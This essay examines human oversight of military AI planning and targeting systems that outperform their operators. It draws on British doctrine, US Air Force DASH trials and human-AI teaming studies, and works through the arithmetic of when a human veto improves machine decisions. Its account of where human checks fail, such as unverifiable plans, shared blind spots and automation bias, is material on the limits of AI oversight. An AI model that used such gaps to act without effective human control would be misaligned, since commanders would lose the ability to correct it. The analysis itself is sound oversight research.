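# Human oversight of military AI that is more competent than its operators

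## Military human-machine teams and what it means to oversee one

In military usage, a human-machine team is a group of people and artificial intelligence (AI) systems that work on a shared task with a human in command. The machines range from drones to headquarters software. Much of this software is for decision support, which means it analyses information and recommends targets, plans or other actions to a human. The operator works directly with the system, and the commander is accountable for the decision. In a small headquarters, one officer may do both. Armed forces want these teams because machines work fast and modern sensors produce more data than any staff can read. Armed forces also promise that people will direct the machines and check what they do. This checking is called human oversight, and its value becomes uncertain once the machine does the task better than the person checking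 it.

Suppose software recommends a course of action (the military term for a proposed plan with its forces, timing and routes) to a major on night duty in a brigade headquarters. The plan is to cross the river at the eastern site before dawn and shell the western site so that the enemy's reserve stays there. The major would have crossed in the west, where the road is better. But the software drew on several thousand sensor reports and compared more variants than a planning staff could in a week, and in exercises its plans have usually beaten the staff's. The major has one minute to accept or reject the plan, because the drones it relies on must soon turn back for fuel.

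This example is fictional, but armed forces are preparing for similar decisions. In 2026, a writer for The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-education site, asked what standard applies to a commander who takes under 90 seconds to authorise a strike recommended by an AI system, and reported that published Australian doctrine had yet to set one. Britain is building a Digital Targeting Web to connect sensors, "deciders" and "effectors" (weapons and other means of acting on a target) across all its forces. The goal for 2030 is to go from sensing to striking "at a pace that overwhelms adversaries", Noah Sylvia reports in *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, a November 2026 paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank.

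### Four acts of oversight

Oversight is the ability to notice a bad machine decision, judge it, stop or change it, and answer for the result. For the major, noticing means realising that something in the plan deserves a second look. Judging means working out whether the plan is worse than the alternatives. Intervening requires a working control, the time to use it and the authority to use it. An intervention that rejects the recommendation outright is a veto. Answering for the result comes later, when a superior, an inquiry or a court asks who decided and why.

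These acts can happen separately. The major can press reject without any idea whether the plan is bad, and a commander can be held responsible for a disaster that nobody in the headquarters noticed in time.

Official accounts tend to discuss every act of oversight except judging. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Human-Machine Teaming* (2018), a joint concept note (JCN 1/18) on how British forces should combine people and machines up to 2035, gives two reasons why fast tactical machines still need human oversight. People must watch for effects that depart from their goals, and they must step in when circumstances go beyond what the machine can handle. Andy Burnham mentioned the same two tasks on 30 November when he called for international guardrails on AI in general, one of them being that "we can tell when it is going wrong and step in" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the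 sand*, 2026). His wording assumes that people can tell when the machine is going wrong, which is the hard part if its plan is better than anything the overseer would have thought of.

In its 2018 note, the UK Ministry of Defence warned that if an AI system filters information so that the operator is left with only one rational choice, the result is an "illusion of a human made decision". The operator can still approve the action and the commander is still accountable for it, but nobody has exercised any judgment.

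Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, argue that human checks on military AI have already failed in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran. They say the checks nominally satisfy the rule that a person must be "in the loop", that is, must take part in the decision before the system acts, but fail because of incentives, political and geopolitical pressure, the opacity of the systems and automation bias, the tendency to follow machine advice more than its quality warrants. A determined government could work on all of these causes, but that would not remove the competence gap, meaning the difference in performance on a given task when the machine does better than its overseer.

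People can check some of the work of a system more competent than they are, because checking is often easier than producing. A driver who could never have worked out a route across a strange city can still check the next instruction against a street sign. Similarly, the major can check whether the eastern bridge is on the map and whether the named battalion exists. But the street sign only confirms that the car is where the navigation system places it, and the driver can't tell from it whether another route would have been quicker. The major has the same difficulty judging whether shelling in the west will hold the enemy's reserve there, because nothing visible from the riverbank can settle that within a minute.

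Trust makes this worse. The UK Ministry of Defence predicted in 2018 that military forces would adopt more automated systems as those systems built up a reliable record, and it treated trust and reliability as what determines how much automation people allow. That is reasonable, but much of the record consists of cases where someone could see that the machine was right. Operators who gained confidence by reading street signs then extend it to advice they cannot check this way, and they leave more of the decision to the machine.

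### The assumption of complementary strengths

People expected the human check to improve the result because the idea of teaming is based on the assumption that people and machines are good at different things. This is a core concept in *Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming* (Kaushal, Lynch and colleagues, 2024), a policy guide for the British and American armed forces. The guide describes teaming as a process with a feedback loop that changes the behaviour of both sides. For example, an operator sends out a drone under rules of engagement that limit what it may do. The drone classifies targets by itself, and its reports change what the operator does next. Artillery has no such loop, since the gunner knows what the gun can do and the gun adds no information of its own. The guide uses "teaming" only for work in physical space and "collaboration" for shared thinking, such as planning, though the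 broader sense of team covers both. According to the guide, humans generally do better where context and creative exploration matter, and machines often do better where the work needs volume, precision, speed or repetition. It advises militaries to hand over as much as possible to machines and move people to the edges of what the machines can do.

The 2018 British note gives a longer list, based on the rule of thumb that a machine will do a task better the more readily people can write down the task's rules and measures. Algorithms sort, count, classify and play games well, but do less well with images, dexterous handling and predicting human behaviour. The UK Ministry of Defence expected humans to stay ahead at understanding context "for a long time". Its example was a soldier storming a building who must tell whether an armed figure is a combatant or a child who has picked up a gun. It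 also cited a 2005 chess tournament that two amateurs won with the help of three computers.

If this picture is right, the human supplies what the machine lacks, so oversight makes the team both safer and more effective. A commander would never have to choose between keeping control and getting the best plan. Much official confidence rests on this assumption, but the 2018 note itself contains reasons to doubt it.

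The note divides the development of military robots and AI into three overlapping phases: "augment; parallel; and supersede". Machines first give low-level help to existing forces, mostly under remote control and with narrow tools such as facial recognition. They then operate alongside older systems as peers. In the last phase, they become cheap and capable enough to make some current capabilities obsolete. The note models these phases on aircraft between the world wars, which at first spotted for battleships' guns and by 1941 had displaced the battleship.

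By supersession, the doctrine staff meant the replacement of expensive equipment such as heavy armour, which depends on fuel tankers that a swarm of cheap drones could destroy. They did not suggest that commanders would become obsolete as battleships had. But one of their examples is hard to reconcile with that limit. They imagined uncrewed combat aircraft with reactions, endurance and "tactical anticipation" beyond those of a human pilot, and noted that an AI program on a 35-dollar computer was already dominating American fighter pilots in simulated combat. Endurance is physical, but anticipation means predicting what an opponent will do, which they count elsewhere in the note among the weaknesses of algorithms. The two passages are probably compatible, because an air duel is a narrow contest with a clear winner. In that case, though, the division of strengths between people and machines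 applies only task by task and can change with the next program. Few tasks depend more on context than applying the legal principles of distinction and proportionality, which require attackers to tell combatants from civilians and to weigh civilian harm against military gain. Yet the UK Ministry of Defence allowed that some highly automated weapons might one day comply with these principles better than people do.

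The Ministry wrote in the preface that the note's assumptions will no longer be valid once artificial general intelligence approaches. It defined this as a machine that can do everything a human brain can do, equally well. That threshold is too high for oversight, because the problem arises as soon as the software in the brigade headquarters is better than the major at one task, such as river crossings.

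Comparative advantage is a sound argument for human-machine teaming, but it gives little support to human oversight. Kaushal and colleagues speak of "comparative advantages", which in the economist's strict sense can exist even when one party is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour the software can draft 60 plans or vet 60 supply requests, while the officer can draft one plan or vet ten requests. In the time each takes to draft one plan, the officer could vet ten requests and the software only one, so if the software's time is scarce, the officer should vet requests. Software time may not stay scarce, since copying a program costs almost nothing, though computing power may still be limited at the front. The argument also shows only that the officer has something useful to do. It gives no reason to think the officer should check the software's plans, and planning is the work the officer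 is relatively worst at in this example.

### Gaps in speed, information and judgment

People who say that a machine outperforms its overseer may mean any of three things, and the remedies differ.

A gap in speed exists when the human would reach an equally good answer but too late. The 2018 note gives the example of the American stock market's "flash crash" of May 2010, in which automated trading systems temporarily wiped out trillions of dollars of value in under 36 minutes. A gap in information exists when the human would reach an equally good answer if given the machine's data. The UK Ministry of Defence also considered this gap unavoidable, because surveillance and open sources already produced more data than people could handle in time. A gap in judgment exists when the human has ample time and all the data but still chooses worse than the machine.

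Some made-up figures show how speed, information and judgment combine. The software's plans succeed in 80 exercises out of 100. The major's own plans succeed in 50 with one minute to think, in 60 with a full day, and in 68 with a full day and every sensor report that the software used. The competence gap is therefore 30 successes, of which 10 come from speed, 8 from information and 12 from judgment. (The split depends somewhat on the order of the steps, since extra data is of little use to someone with only a minute to read it.) A slower procedure can recover the 10 lost to speed, if the enemy allows time for it, and better access to the data can recover the 8 lost to information, but neither recovers the 12 lost to judgment.

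British official language mostly describes the first two gaps, in speed and information. In *Defence*, a written answer to Parliament of 4 February, the defence minister Luke Pollard (2026) said that AI could improve the speed, accuracy and consistency with which forces process information for targeting, and that this did not diminish the need for "robust human judgement". Having the machine process information and the human judge it is sensible when the machine's advantage is in speed or information. When the machine also has better judgment, this division gives the human the part of the work that the machine does better.

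### Accountability, and authority over aims

The British position is firm on answering, the last of the four acts. The UK Ministry of Defence wrote in *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024), its reply to a parliamentary committee on AI in weapons, that accountability for military effects "can never be delegated to a machine". The Ministry assigns that accountability through the chain of command, rules of engagement and a system of named duty holders for safety. Pollard's answer of February 2026 repeated the principle for decisions on the use of force. In another written answer on 23 April, *Armed Forces*, Pollard (2026) ruled out autonomous capabilities that operate without "context appropriate human involvement".

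The UK Ministry of Defence explained in 2024 that human involvement occurs at many points in a system's life, wherever authorised and suitably qualified people use their judgement to direct or limit what the system does. Even an engineer who sets a limit years before a battle counts as involved in this sense. The Ministry also expected more autonomy to be appropriate at sea or in high-speed air defence than in a crowded city.

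By the end of May 2026 ministers were reconsidering even this, according to the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*. Al Carns, the armed forces minister, told the newspaper that there must always be a human in the loop, but that forces must be able to "take the human out of the loop when required". Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports another official's argument that adversaries "won't care about having a human in the loop". The reported arguments for the change concerned drone warfare and what enemies would do, and did not address whether humans or machines choose targets better. The change would still comply with the letter of the rule on accountability, since the commander who launched the weapon could still answer for it.

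A rule about who is responsible for a decision concerns people, so it remains valid however skilled machines become. For the same reason, it cannot show that the responsible person was able to judge the decision. The Lords committee had asked that operators understand a weapon's workings and limits well enough to have the "confidence and capacity to override decisions where necessary". The Ministry agreed, adding only that operators need less technical knowledge than engineers. Such training is worthwhile, but an operator may know exactly how a planning system works and still be unable to tell that a particular plan is bad.

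On any view, the human keeps authority over the aim. Skill at reaching an objective confers no right to choose that objective or to decide how many lives it is worth. The brigade commander wants to be across the river by dawn and will accept certain losses to get there. Planning software has no authority to change the deadline or the acceptable losses, however well it plans. The 2018 note likewise states that risk "will remain a human responsibility".

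Aims can't be kept entirely separate from the plan, though. Shelling the western site may save soldiers at the eastern one but hit a village. The major doesn't need to be good at planning to forbid that, but does need the authority to do so and the knowledge that people still live there. The estimate of how many remain comes from the same software that proposed the shelling.

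## How far AI planners already outperform military staff

The strongest public evidence that software can out-plan a military staff comes from the US Air Force. Since April 2025 it has run two-week trials in Las Vegas called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Software developers watch air battle managers (the people who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight), write a tool for one part of the managers' job, and test it in a simulated battle. In the third round, in autumn 2025, the best tool produced plans in less than a minute, and they were workable twice as often as the human crews' plans. This is a large gap in competence, but the trial measured something narrower than skill at war.

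### The third DASH trial

The task in DASH 3 was to generate courses of action for a battle. Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the programme, gave the example of a bomber that could attack from several directions. Each approach has its own risks and needs its own well-timed refuelling, reconnaissance, cyber support and suppression of enemy air defences. Other problems were further from an airman's daily work, such as protecting a disabled, drifting navy ship. Six companies and one in-house military team built the tools, and the operators came from the United States, Canada and Britain.

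Henley says in the official account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, that the AI tools produced plans in under a minute, taking account of risk, fuel, timing, routes and the mix of forces. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 97% of the best tool's plans.

Most of the caveats come from Ohlund himself, in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers deliberately chose problems that were outside the operators' normal training and spanned air, sea, space and other domains. They gave the operators one hour and kept them under pressure throughout. Most of the operators knew air operations best. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare, though SIGNAL Media's *Navigating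 ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* reports that the group also included senior people. To let the companies take part, the Air Force replaced its classified performance data with unclassified approximations, which the operators had never worked with.

People and machines received the same briefing of about 20 pages, from the commander's intent to spreadsheets on missiles and jammers. Under pressure, the people forgot or misremembered much of it. The winning company had standardised all the data, adjusted every spreadsheet and translated the written passages into a form its software could use. The 97% result depended on this human work.

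Ohlund's figures also compare the best of seven tools with typical human performance. Henley's article gives no results for the other six tools or for the best human crew. It also gives no sample size, so 97% could mean 29 plans out of 30 or 970 out of 1,000. Choosing the best tool after the test slightly overstates its ability, because the top score is partly luck. If seven equally good tools each had a true success rate of 85% and each produced 30 plans, the luckiest would score about 93% on average. Luck on that scale can't explain the gap between 48% and 97%, but the typical tool may have been much worse than the best one.

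The human score of 48% doesn't show that the machine had better judgment. The operators were short of time and lost track of the data, which are gaps in speed and information. If a second group of officers had still lost with a full day and a searchable copy of the spreadsheets, the Air Force would have had evidence of a gap in judgment, but nobody ran that test. Still, 48% may be a fair estimate of how a staff would perform under bad conditions in a real war, when people would also be tired, short of time and facing unfamiliar problems.

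Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the tools was ready for operational use. In the Air Force's model, generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

### The other DASH rounds

In April 2025, DASH 1 tested tools that work out which actions are possible and permissible towards a given object, such as striking an enemy unit or resupplying a friendly one. American and Canadian staff played one scenario without AI and then a similar one with it. An Air Force colonel said in Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making* that with the tools the staff made decisions seven times faster and found three times as many valid solutions, and that the machine's errors were "on par with human error".

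In DASH 2, that summer, the tools only had to match weapons to targets. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) again reports that they were about as accurate as humans and much faster, with two companies each producing more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Major General Robert Claude was less enthusiastic, telling reporters that the operators had made three plans in about 16 minutes and the software ten in about eight seconds, but that some of the ten would not have worked. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) describes the errors as subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gives the example of choosing a weapon with an infrared sensor for a target under cloud.

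According to the Department of War, one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations in one case from 70% to over 90%. That 70% and the later 97% come from different tasks, so comparing them does not show whether the software improved. DASH 3 also could not show whether anyone had fixed the problem with clouds, because its simulation did not fully include weather and staff had to announce airfield closures and delays by hand. The failures of DASH 2 are weak evidence of what planning software can do now, since developers had two weeks to write those tools and Claude expected longer development to reduce the errors.

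The official accounts of the 2026 rounds contain no figure comparable to the 97%. In May the Air Force linked tools from three companies. The first identified possible actions, the second matched weapons to them and the third built the full plan. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) quotes a captain who took part as saying that one tasking had taken the team 50 minutes to an hour, and that with the tools they finished five or six in that time. The organisers also saw more and better plans in the second week, after developers had acted on the operators' complaints. These results are for people working with the tools and don't show how the tools would have done alone. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysis was continuing and that early trends on speed matched the previous rounds (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026).

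In the July round, researchers tracked the decision process in each trial and concluded that good tools free up operators' attention. Ohlund said the series was moving towards ambiguous problems with "no perfect answer" (Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*). Such problems are more like war, but they make the percentage of valid plans a less useful score.

### Staff work, examinations and air combat

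Before a military staff proposes a course of action, it does mission analysis, which means reading the orders and intelligence and stating the problem. In *Enhancing Mission Analysis*, Weist and Kepley (2026) compared 14 students at the US Army's Command and General Staff College who did this by hand with two who used AI agents. The 14 took about five hours and the pair took two, or roughly 70 hours of labour against four. The pair's briefing scored 60% "equivalence" with the human one, and 90% without the slides that needed maps and diagrams, which the agents couldn't draw. A score of 100% meant an exact match with the 14 students' work, so the AI-assisted briefing could not have scored higher than theirs however good its analysis was. Weist and Kepley thought its problem and mission statements were clearer than the human versions. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that in a wargame at the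 same college, participants with AI identified substantially more risks and branches (points where a plan may have to change), but people still had to catch hallucinations and planning errors.

The US Army War College educates senior officers and gives its students an oral examination after their core courses. In *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?*, Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton (2026) gave four commercial AI models the same examination, and all four passed. Six of the eight examiners rated the models' overall performance average or better compared with graduating students, though the examiners knew they were examining machines and some sessions lasted only 15 minutes. Boyce and colleagues conclude that the models showed strategic knowledge at the level the examination measures, but say that the test does not reproduce the judgment that command requires. That is fair, though the test has the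 same limit when officers take it.

*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026), published in October, was a more demanding test. It gave 20 models ten invented crises, each described in ten to twelve incomplete and partly contradictory documents, and asked for a mission analysis. Experts wrote 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements for the answers, and the best model met 62% of them. Across the main group of 16 models, the pass rate was 58% for points that a single document stated outright and 33% for points that the model had to infer. The researchers had no human briefs for comparison, because a planning team needs a week or more to write one, so nobody knows whether a military staff would score above or below 62%.

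Air combat should be easier to measure because a mock dogfight has a winner, but the scores are mostly secret. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that officials declined to give the number of wins after an AI-flown jet fought a mock dogfight against a human-flown F-16 in 2023. In June 2025 an AI agent called Centaur flew a Swedish Gripen E against a crewed Gripen beyond visual range. The War Zone's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025) quotes Marcus Wandt, a test pilot and executive at Saab, which makes the aircraft, as saying it was "not a given" that a human would win. Saab has an interest in that conclusion and published no tally.

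By September 2026 AI systems were routinely flying mock dogfights within visual range, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*. In July the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA (2026), had announced that an AI agent was flying a modified standard F-16. Its programme manager said that many hard questions remained about performance in the "extreme fog and friction" of war. AI pilots may already be better than human pilots in close combat, but without published scores nobody outside these programmes can tell by how much.

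### Which parts of a plan anyone can check

DASH 3 used the standard "viable", which means that a plan could work. Staff can check much of this with arithmetic, such as whether the bomber has enough fuel for its route and whether the tanker reaches the meeting point in time. In the river crossing, the major's staff could confirm that the guns reach the western site and that the drones can stay over the eastern one until dawn.

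Nobody can calculate what the shelling will do to the enemy's reserve, but it will at least become clear in the battle. The staff may never find out whether crossing in the east was the best available plan, because the brigade will carry out only one plan. If it crosses in the east and loses 30 soldiers, nobody will learn how many it would have lost in the west. Even a disaster would be weak evidence against the plan, because a plan with an 80% chance of success fails one time in five, and the inquiry would have only one failure to examine.

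Simulation helps because a staff can run both crossings hundreds of times against a simulated enemy, but the results show only which plan works better against that enemy. Eliahu Niewood, who directs studies and analysis for the Department of the Air Force, said on 30 November that the fog of war "is not something we really know how to incorporate" in wargames (Losey (2026), in *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*). He hopes AI versions of commanders and operators will help, and plans to use the same AI tools to explore both sides' options. That would make wargames richer, but a plan could then do well because the same software produced both it and the simulated enemy.

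Experts can't fully settle the question either, because they disagree with each other. When four trained planners graded the same 190 items for Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, they split two against two on 26 of them. Their agreement was 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They were deciding only whether a briefing met a written requirement, which is much easier than judging whether one plan is better than another.

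The parts of a plan that a person can check most easily, such as fuel, timing and facts stated in a document, tend to be the parts where software makes the fewest mistakes, which complicates oversight. Outright omissions made up 60% of the failures that Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues found. An officer who checks every line of a briefing that omits something may find no errors.

### Better on average and better in every case

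"More competent" therefore has a fairly firm meaning when applied to a plan's feasibility. When applied to results, its meaning is statistical, in that the machine's plans succeed more often over many exercises. Neither meaning implies that the machine's plan is better in a particular case.

Suppose the DASH 3 rates hold over 100 problems, with one plan from each side per problem, and the machine's failures are independent of the humans' failures. Only the machine would have a viable plan in about 50 problems, and only the human would in one or two. A person would have to identify those one or two problems among the hundred to gain anything from them.

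AI planners' failures are rarely spread evenly across situations, so an overall average would hide a model's weakness in a particular one. *WARBENCH* (2026), a test of nine language models on tactical scenarios, reports that they made their best decisions in open or desert terrain and substantially worse ones in cities. Against an enemy with overwhelming numbers or technology, they often abandoned doctrine and recommended early retreat or hopeless attacks. The test dates from March, and newer models may have improved in cities.

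The human score of 48% in DASH 3 is also an average across people with very different amounts of experience and problems ranging from a routine airstrike to a drifting ship. An experienced air planner might have matched the best tool on the airstrike and done far worse on the ship.

In the fictional brigade, the software's plans succeeded in 80 of 100 exercises, and the major's, made with a minute to think, succeeded in 50. Suppose 80 of those exercises took place in open country, where the software succeeded 72 times, and 20 in towns, where it succeeded 8 times. The major succeeded half the time in both. The software then has a much higher success rate overall and in open country, but in towns it succeeds 40% of the time and the major 50%. If the eastern crossing leads straight into a town, relying on the software's overall record would mean choosing the planner less likely to succeed there.

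## When a human veto improves a better machine's decisions

The major can be a worse planner than the software and still improve its decisions by vetoing mainly bad plans. The better the software is, the more selective the vetoes must be, because there are fewer bad plans to catch and more good ones to reject by mistake.

### The arithmetic of a veto

Start with a decision that has only two answers, such as whether a vehicle on a screen is an enemy rocket launcher. Let p be the probability that the software is right. The overseer's hit rate, h, is the share of wrong recommendations that the overseer rejects. The false alarm rate, f, is the share of right recommendations that the overseer rejects. Rejecting one answer means adopting the other, so the final decision is right if the software is right and the overseer accepts, or if the software is wrong and the overseer rejects. This gives

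accuracy with a veto = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)h

Compared with the software alone, the veto gains (1 − p)h and loses pf. It therefore raises accuracy only if

h/f > p/(1 − p)

The right-hand side is the odds that the software is correct, which are 3 to 1 at 75% accuracy and 19 to 1 at 95%.

Suppose a hypothetical overseer rejects 60% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones, a ratio of 6. In 1,000 decisions, the software that is right 75% of the time makes 250 mistakes. The overseer corrects 150 of them but rejects 75 right answers, so accuracy rises to 82.5%. The software that is right 95% of the time makes only 50 mistakes. The overseer corrects 30 of them but rejects 95 right answers, so accuracy falls to 88.5%, even though the overseer's rejection rates haven't changed. This overseer's veto leaves accuracy unchanged when the software is right six times out of seven, or about 86% of the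 time.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi show in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) that when the machine is more accurate than the human, human vetoes improve its decisions if and only if more than half of them are right. In the example, two-thirds of the vetoes are right with the weaker software and only 24% with the stronger. A headquarters could apply this test to a log of past vetoes even if nobody there could have judged the recommendations at the time. But it would have to find out afterwards what the right answer was, which is sometimes possible when the decision was about a vehicle but rarely when it was about a plan.

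The calculation keeps h and f fixed while the software improves, but real overseers' rates may change. The mistakes that remain in better software are probably subtler, which would lower h. Growing trust would probably lower both rates, and the result would then depend on which fell faster.

### When one error is worse than the other

Commanders consider some errors worse than others, but accuracy counts them all equally. Suppose that striking the wrong target is k times as bad as missing a real one, and that software with 95% accuracy recommends 1,000 strikes. The overseer vetoes 30 of the 50 wrong strikes and 95 of the 950 correct ones. These vetoes do more good than harm if k exceeds 95/30, or about 3.2, even though they raise the total number of errors from 50 to 115. In general, k must exceed pf/((1 − p)h), where p is the software's accuracy, f is the share of correct recommendations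 the overseer vetoes, and h is the share of wrong ones the overseer vetoes.

Many people would put k well above 3 if the vehicle might be a family car. They have a good reason to keep a human veto over very accurate targeting software, even if they don't think the human is the better judge.

The same reasoning counts against overrides in the other direction. If the software advises holding fire and the overseer has the same hit and false alarm rates, overruling it hits 30 more real targets but adds 95 wrongful strikes. That is worse than following the software's advice for any k above about a third. With these figures, an officer should be free to cancel a strike that the software recommends but not to order one that it advises against.

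Very high values of k also weaken the case for the veto. Above about 43, the commander would do better to reject all of the software's strike recommendations than to rely on this overseer. Designers can also make the software itself more cautious. If a wrongful strike is ten times as bad as a missed target, the software should recommend a strike only when the probability that the target is real exceeds 10/11. It would be harder for a human veto to improve on this software, but the approach requires the software's probabilities to be trustworthy.

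How cautious the software should be depends on the person watching it. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, studied automated alarms of the kind found in cockpits, factories and power plants. They modelled the alarm and its operator as two noisy detectors whose errors partly overlap. They showed that the threshold that works best for the alarm alone, which designers usually chose, is not the best one for the alarm and operator together. They expected large gains from adjusting the alarm to the operator's workload.

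### Plans need a replacement

Rejecting a bad plan does not produce a good one. Someone has to supply a substitute, and if the substitute is sound with probability r, accuracy becomes

p(1 − f) + [pf + (1 − p)h]r

If p and r are the rates of the best tool and the human crews in DASH 3, 0.97 and 0.48, the same invented overseer rejects 97 sound plans and 18 unsound ones out of 1,000. About 55 of the 115 replacements are sound, so overall accuracy falls from 97% to about 93%. The veto would help only if h/f exceeded 35. Even a flawless overseer, who rejected all 30 unsound plans and no sound ones, would raise the number of sound plans only from 970 to 984.

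This is an illustration, not a forecast for any headquarters. The Air Force did not publish how often its battle managers reject good or bad plans. The formula also assumes that problems the software gets wrong are no harder than usual for the human, which overestimates the human's performance if some problems are hard for everyone.

Whether a veto improves accuracy depends heavily on where the replacement plan comes from. If the overseer asked the software for a second plan instead of writing one, and 90% of those second plans were sound, accuracy would end up slightly above 97%. Vetoes with the same hit and false alarm rates that lowered accuracy before would now raise it slightly. But the second plan might well share the first one's flaw, and second plans would then be sound less often in the cases where the veto was right.

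The value of p also has to be the one for the situation at hand. In the made-up exercises, the major did better than the software in towns, so even rejecting its plans at random would improve the results there. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, call it "handover" when a human takes over at the boundary of a machine's competence, and consider it less demanding than detecting errors one by one. The major has to recognise a town and know the software's record in towns, but doesn't have to find the flaw in the plan.

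### Evidence from people working with AI

Campagner and colleagues reanalysed seven medical studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI system's answer and then made a final decision. Their counts are detailed enough to calculate h and f for each group.

| Task | AI alone | h | f | h/f | h/f needed | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee injuries (MRI) | 80% | 0.66 | 0.20 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 77% |
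| Heart rhythms (ECG) | 70% | 0.29 | 0.17 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 66% |
| Intestinal bleeding | 83% | 0.49 | 0.16 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 78% |
| Small-bowel lesions | 81% | 0.39 | 0.10 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 80% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 80% | 0.63 | 0.10 | 6.1 | 4.0 | 84% |
| Colorectal lesions | 73% | 0.42 | 0.05 | 7.6 | 2.7 | 80% |
| Spinal fractures (X-ray) | 78% | 0.86 | 0.11 | 7.7 | 3.5 | 88% |

In the first four studies, the AI was more accurate than the unaided clinicians, and the final decisions were worse than the AI's. In the last three, the unaided clinicians were slightly better than the AI, and the combination was more accurate than either alone. The colitis group had almost the same rates as the invented overseer, so the overseer's rates are at least realistic for doctors.

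Campagner and colleagues call the first pattern a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI system discourages people from correcting it. The knee study doesn't fit that description well. Its radiologists caught two-thirds of the AI's errors, a larger share than the colorectal specialists did. They did worse than the AI because they also rejected a fifth of its right answers. The studies have limits, since five of the seven used a simulated AI system and some involved few clinicians. None of the AI systems was right more than 83% of the time, and even the best ratio in the table, 7.7, would be too low for a human veto to improve the decisions of a machine that is right more than about 88% of the time.

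*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. It reports differences in Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. People with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better. Combining them gained 0.46 over the human alone when the human was better than the AI, and lost 0.54 compared with the AI alone when the AI was better.

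One of the experiments in their review used the same set-up for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and people with the AI 69%. In classifying birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the machine. This is plausible, and it implies that people overseeing a more competent machine would tend to be worse at judging when to overrule it.

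The same team has since repeated the review with experiments on generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the papers. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports a similar pattern across 420 papers, almost none of which were in the first review. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53, but fell short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because most researchers never tested the AI by itself, and it shrinks to 0.20 without the outliers.

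Neither review settles the matter for military planning. Most of the experiments in the 2024 review asked people to choose from fixed options. In the minority that asked them to create something, people and AI together did slightly better than either alone, though the gain could be due to chance. A military course of action involves both kinds of task, since a staff creates it and a commander then accepts or rejects it. The 2026 review also found better results where people and AI did different parts of a task. Such teams may work well, but their human members do part of the work rather than check a finished recommendation.

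These results are somewhat reassuring for an army that may not legally let the machine decide alone. Its alternative is to have a human decide alone, and a human and machine together usually do better than that. Involving the human loses some accuracy compared with the machine alone, but an army can knowingly accept that loss for legal or moral reasons.

In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* gives several reasons why people reject so much good advice. It draws on a 2025 paper by Rieger, Onnasch, Roesler and Manzey about highly reliable decision support. People underestimate how good the systems are, even after seeing the statistics, and they prefer human advice to the same advice from a machine. Above all, the person who is legally responsible wants to contribute something, and approving every recommendation feels wrong. If this is right, stressing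 a commander's accountability could raise the false alarm rate. Better machines may not solve this problem. *Leaving money on the table* (2025) reports an experiment in which 127 people did a detection task with and without a diagnostic aid. They used the aid less efficiently as it became more useful.

### Requiring two people to agree on a veto

One remedy that follows from the formula is to require two overseers, judging independently, to agree on a veto, because their ratios then multiply. Two copies of the invented overseer would jointly reject 36% of wrong recommendations and 1% of right ones, a ratio of 36. They would raise the software's accuracy from 95% to almost 96%, whereas one overseer alone would lower it to 88.5%.

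Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, tested a version of the human veto on ten existing datasets, from skin cancer to deepfake videos. A person and an AI system judge each case separately, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. The machine is therefore overruled only when two people independently reach the opposite answer. In all ten datasets, this method did better than showing people the AI's advice, by about 4.5 percentage points on average.

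Real people's judgments, however, are far from independent. When the first person disagreed with the AI, the second person backed the first 47% of the time if the AI was wrong and 29% of the time if it was right. The second opinion therefore improved the ratio of good to bad overrides by a factor of only about 1.6. Berger and colleagues found that people and the AI tended to go wrong on the same cases, which *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) calls shared blind spots. Two officers from the same staff college looking at the same screen would probably share even more blind spots.

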